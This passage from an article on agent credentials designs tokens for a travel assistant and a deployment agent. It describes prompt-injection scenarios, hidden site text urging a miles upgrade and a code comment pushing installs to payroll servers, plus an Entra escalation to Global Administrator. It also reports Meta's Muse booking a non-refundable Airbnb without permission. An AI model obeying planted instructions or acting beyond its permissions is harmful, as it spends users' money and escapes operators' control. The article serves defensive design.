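This is a commitment to the difference, $320. The seller can't read the difference, but the agent can prove that it lies between 0 and 2³² − 1. If the price were $1,600, the difference would be −$100. In this arithmetic, a negative number becomes a positive one far above that range, so the agent couldn't produce a valid proof.

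*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a working system in which the roles are reversed and the agent proves that a hidden order is below a public cap. The proof is 608 bytes long and takes 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 millisecond to check. It is tied to one order, and attempts to reuse it for another failed. Existing agent protocols have no place for such a proof, so Gopalakrishna added a place for it to the Model Context Protocol and to Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents.

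Gopalakrishna stresses that the proof does not show where the hidden value came from. This is a serious problem for a bank balance, which the agent might invent, but it matters less for Sarah's limit, because she sets the limit by signing it.

The seller could still work out the limit by asking about one price after another. If it knows that the limit is a whole number of dollars below 2,048, it can halve the possibilities with each price and find the exact figure in 11 questions. The agent should therefore answer only for a price that the seller has signed and must honour.

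### A credential for Sarah's assistant

Suppose a company called Hearth runs Sarah's assistant, and her airline lets agents connect through customers' accounts. Sarah logs in to her airline account and approves the assistant's access for watching fares. The airline's authorization server then issues the assistant a token. The table applies the earlier three-part test for including a claim.

| Claim | Value | Issuer | Airline's check | Decision and reason |
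|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient and expiry | `api.airline.example`; 15 minutes | Airline | Its own address and clock | Include: a copy is useless elsewhere and soon expires |
| Agent's key | A public key for this airline only | Airline, from the key the agent sends | New signature with each request | Include: a thief needs more than the token |
| Account | `acct-7719` | Airline | Its own records | Include: shows whose account it is without a name |
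| Agent | `agent-3f2a`, for this airline only | Airline | Its list of approved agents | Include: Sarah can cut off the agent and keep her account |
| Operator | Hearth's register and number | Airline, after checking Hearth | Register lookup and Hearth's signature | Include: the airline needs someone who can stop the agent |
| Permission | `fares.read` | Airline, after Sarah's approval | Comparison with the request | Include: it rules out spending miles |
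| Person who asked | `Tom`, her husband | Hearth | None | Leave out: the airline can't check it, and only Sarah may approve spending |
| Passport details | Name and nationality | Government | Government's signature | Leave out: they matter for flying, not for watching fares |
| Model | `M-4.2` | Hearth | None from outside | Leave out: the permission is the same for any model |
| Trust score | 72 | A scoring company | Its signature | Leave out: 72 has no agreed meaning |

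With this token, the airline would have refused to redeem the 120,000 miles, whether the request came from Tom or from a hijacker. If the assistant finds a good flight, it can ask for a second token that covers only that booking:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "https://airline.example/award_booking",
    "actions": ["redeem"],
    "offer": "offer-88213",
    "max_miles": 25000
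  }]
}
```

Before issuing it, the airline shows Sarah the flight, the passenger and the price in miles on her phone. She approves with a passkey. A zero-knowledge proof is unnecessary because the airline runs the account and has to know how many miles to deduct.

The design fails if the assistant still has Sarah's password, because it could log in as her. So the airline should ask for the passkey before every large redemption, including those that appear to come from Sarah. Loosemore similarly recommends treating a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a person is present.

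The passport-based credential that Indicio proposes would better protect the airline if a thief took over her whole account and registered a new passkey. It seems excessive for watching fares, but reasonable for an unusually large redemption or one that follows a change of passkey. Indicio has shown that an agent can verify a person's credential, but having agents prove delegated authority to each other is still on its roadmap.

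### A credential for a deployment agent

Quill, the software company that wrote Dana's agent, also uses an agent to install new versions of its billing program. An engineer, Priya, approves each change, and the agent then asks Quill's deployment service to install it on the servers customers use.

| Claim | Value | Issuer | Service's check | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient and expiry | `deploy.quill.example`; five minutes | Quill's authorization server | Its own address and clock | Include: a copy is useless elsewhere and soon expires |
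| Agent's key | A new public key for each run | Authorization server, from the key the agent sends | New signature with each request | Include: a thief needs more than the token |
| Running instance | `run-118` | Quill's platform | List of running agents | Include: staff can stop this run and trace its changes |
| Principal | `priya@quill.example` | Authorization server | Her approval in the change system | Include: the agent can't approve its own work |
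| Permission | Install build `b71e...` on the billing servers once | Authorization server | The build's hash and the record of past installations | Include: it rules out other builds and other servers |
| Model version | `M-4.2` | Platform | List of tested versions | Include: Quill has tested only some versions |
| Configuration hash | `9c1f...` | Platform | List of approved configurations | Include: a new prompt or tool needs a review |
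| Operator | Quill's register number | Platform | Company register | Leave out: the service accepts only Quill's agents |
| Safety certificate | 6 of 500 attacks succeeded | Example Labs | The lab's record | Leave out: Quill can read it when it approves the configuration |
| Purpose | "Fix invoice rounding" | Priya | None that software can do | Leave out: the change system already records it |

The model version and the hash belong in the token only if the deployment service can't look them up. If the service can query the platform for what `run-118` is running now, it should, because the result will be more current than any token.

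Quill doesn't need selective disclosure either. In the basic version of the scheme in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, the service has to see the agent's full list of tools to recompute the list's hash. An airline doesn't need to see that list, but Quill already knows what's in it because Quill wrote it. The paper also describes the basic version as sufficient for routine use inside an organisation.

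Both credentials need a recipient, an expiry time, a key, an agent identifier, a principal and a permission. The operator appears only in Sarah's, because the airline is dealing with an outside company, whereas the deployment service already knows that Quill runs the agent. The model and configuration appear only in Quill's because Quill can check them and has a rule that depends on them.

The identifiers also last for different lengths of time. The airline needs a stable identifier so that a block on Sarah's assistant still works next month, and this reveals little more because the airline already knows her account. Quill's identifier can last for a single run because Quill can block the agent by its configuration.

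### A stolen token

A thief who copies either token from a log can't use it without the agent's key. A thief who also has the key can only read fares with Sarah's token, and can use Quill's only once, to install a build that Priya has already approved.

Stealing the means of getting tokens is worse than stealing a token. In Microsoft Entra, agents can't hold login secrets; only the blueprints they are created from can. Compass Security tested what an attacker could do with the account of a blueprint's owner. The tester added a new one-year secret to the blueprint and used it to get a token as one of the blueprint's agents. The token lasted only ten minutes, but the agent could assign administrator roles. The tester used the token to make the owner's account a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in the directory.

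Every claim in that token was genuine. Binding the token to a key wouldn't have helped, because the attacker could have supplied a new key. Quill therefore needs to restrict who can add secrets and which permissions any agent can hold. The deployment service should also look up Priya's approval in a system that the blueprint's owner can't change.

### An agent misled by text it reads

Suppose a travel site contains a hidden instruction to spend all available miles on an upgrade. If the assistant obeys, the airline refuses the request because the token allows only `fares.read`. If the instruction instead leads the assistant to propose a bad flight, Sarah may notice on the airline's confirmation screen.

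The customer may still approve it by mistake, so a cancellation period would help, especially for purchases she can't otherwise reverse. Meta employees who tested Muse reported internally that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission, according to Biometric Update. Meta called the problems its testers found isolated incidents.

Quill's agent might read a comment in the code with an instruction to install the build on the payroll servers too. The service would refuse, because the permission covers only the billing servers. But if an attacker has hidden harmful code in the approved build, every check passes. The agent's model and configuration also stay the same, because the text it reads while working isn't part of its configuration.

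Quill needs limits on the installation itself. The deployment service should run tests that the agent can't edit, install the build on 1% of the servers first, and restore the old version automatically if errors rise.

### A sub-agent spawned mid-task

If Sarah's assistant starts a second agent to compare fares, that agent can't use the assistant's token because it has a different key. The second agent has to get its own token, which under McGuinness's rules also records the assistant. But if the assistant gives its key to the second agent, the airline can't tell them apart.

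The airline doesn't really need to know about the second agent. The assistant could fetch the fares and pass them on to that agent, which would also keep the airline from learning what other companies work for the assistant. Hiding a delegation chain cryptographically is difficult. *PCC* (2026) notes that even when a proof reveals nothing about the chain to the service, the number of steps in the chain may be visible to the holder or to an outside company that computes the proof.

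Narrowing the permission at each step doesn't limit total spending. Suppose an agent may spend 25,000 miles and starts four others with the same limit each. No single permission is wider than the original, but together the four allow 100,000 miles. Sarah's second token avoids this because it covers a single offer that the airline can redeem only once.

Quill's service should similarly count installations by change, not by agent. It should also check the second agent's own configuration.

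### A model upgrade

Sarah's airline won't notice if Hearth changes the model. That is acceptable, since the new model can't spend miles without her approval either. It may choose worse flights, but that is for Sarah and Hearth to resolve.

Quill's service refuses the upgraded agent until somebody has tested and approved the new version. The agent can still pass with a token from before the upgrade until that token expires, and for longer if the platform issues new tokens from old evidence. More seriously, a company that rents a model to Quill could change the model but keep its name, which would leave the hash the same. Protecting against this failure therefore also depends on gradual rollout and automatic rollback.

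The check can also halt harmless work. To avoid this, Quill can approve the new configuration before the upgrade and keep the old one on the list for a day or two.

### A claim the verifier doesn't know

Suppose Hearth adds its own signed statement to each request, with the claim `monthly_miles: 30000`. The airline's software doesn't recognise the claim and ignores it, so nobody enforces the monthly limit Sarah believes she has.

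The design avoids this if the airline accepts limits only through its own authorization server. That server would reject a monthly limit it didn't support, so Hearth would find out immediately.

Quill could have the same problem while it updates its deployment service if a server still running the old software ignores a new claim, `business_hours_only`. A new type of permission would solve this too. Alternatively, the service could apply the time limit to every installation, whatever the token contains.

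### A checklist for any set of claims

Some of these questions adapt the list that Indicio suggests businesses put to companies selling agents.

1. What decision would each claim change, and could the service get the same fact more simply?
2. Who checked the claim, how and when?
3. Does the permission specify the action, the recipient, the total amount, the expiry time and the number of uses?
4. Could two services recognise the same agent by comparing identifiers, keys or unusual combinations of claims?
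5. Does an outside company take part in every check? If so, what does it see, what does it charge, and what happens when its system fails?
6. Will a service that doesn't understand a restriction refuse the request?
7. How quickly can someone cut off the agent everywhere, and will the person's own account still work?
8. If every claim is true and the agent is misled, what limits the damage, and who can undo it?
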